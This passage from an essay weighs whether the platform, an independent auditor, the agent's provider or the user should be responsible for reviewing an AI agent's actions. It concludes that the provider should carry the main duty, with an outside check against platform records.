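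**The platform** has a record that the agent's provider usually can't alter, and staff who already investigate fraud. It can also compare the behaviour of many agents. But it doesn't know what the user asked for, and a shop with its own agent has a reason to find fault with a rival's. Asking every email service to judge whether messages match their senders' intentions would also require a lot of surveillance.

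An independent auditor could compare the provider's records with the platform's and publish the results, even if they reflected badly on both companies. That would be more credible than either company checking itself. But someone has to pay the auditor and grant access, and a company that does both can choose which product the auditor tests and when. An auditor who samples a few hundred actions also won't catch a particular user's mistaken email before the recipient reads it.

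Of the four, the provider is the strongest candidate for the main duty to review the agent's actions, because it can investigate a complaint with evidence the user doesn't have and prevent the same mistake from happening to others. An outsider needs to check the provider's reviews against platform records, because the provider shouldn't have the final say. Users should still be responsible for the instructions they give, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms currently also make them responsible for how the agent carries those instructions out.
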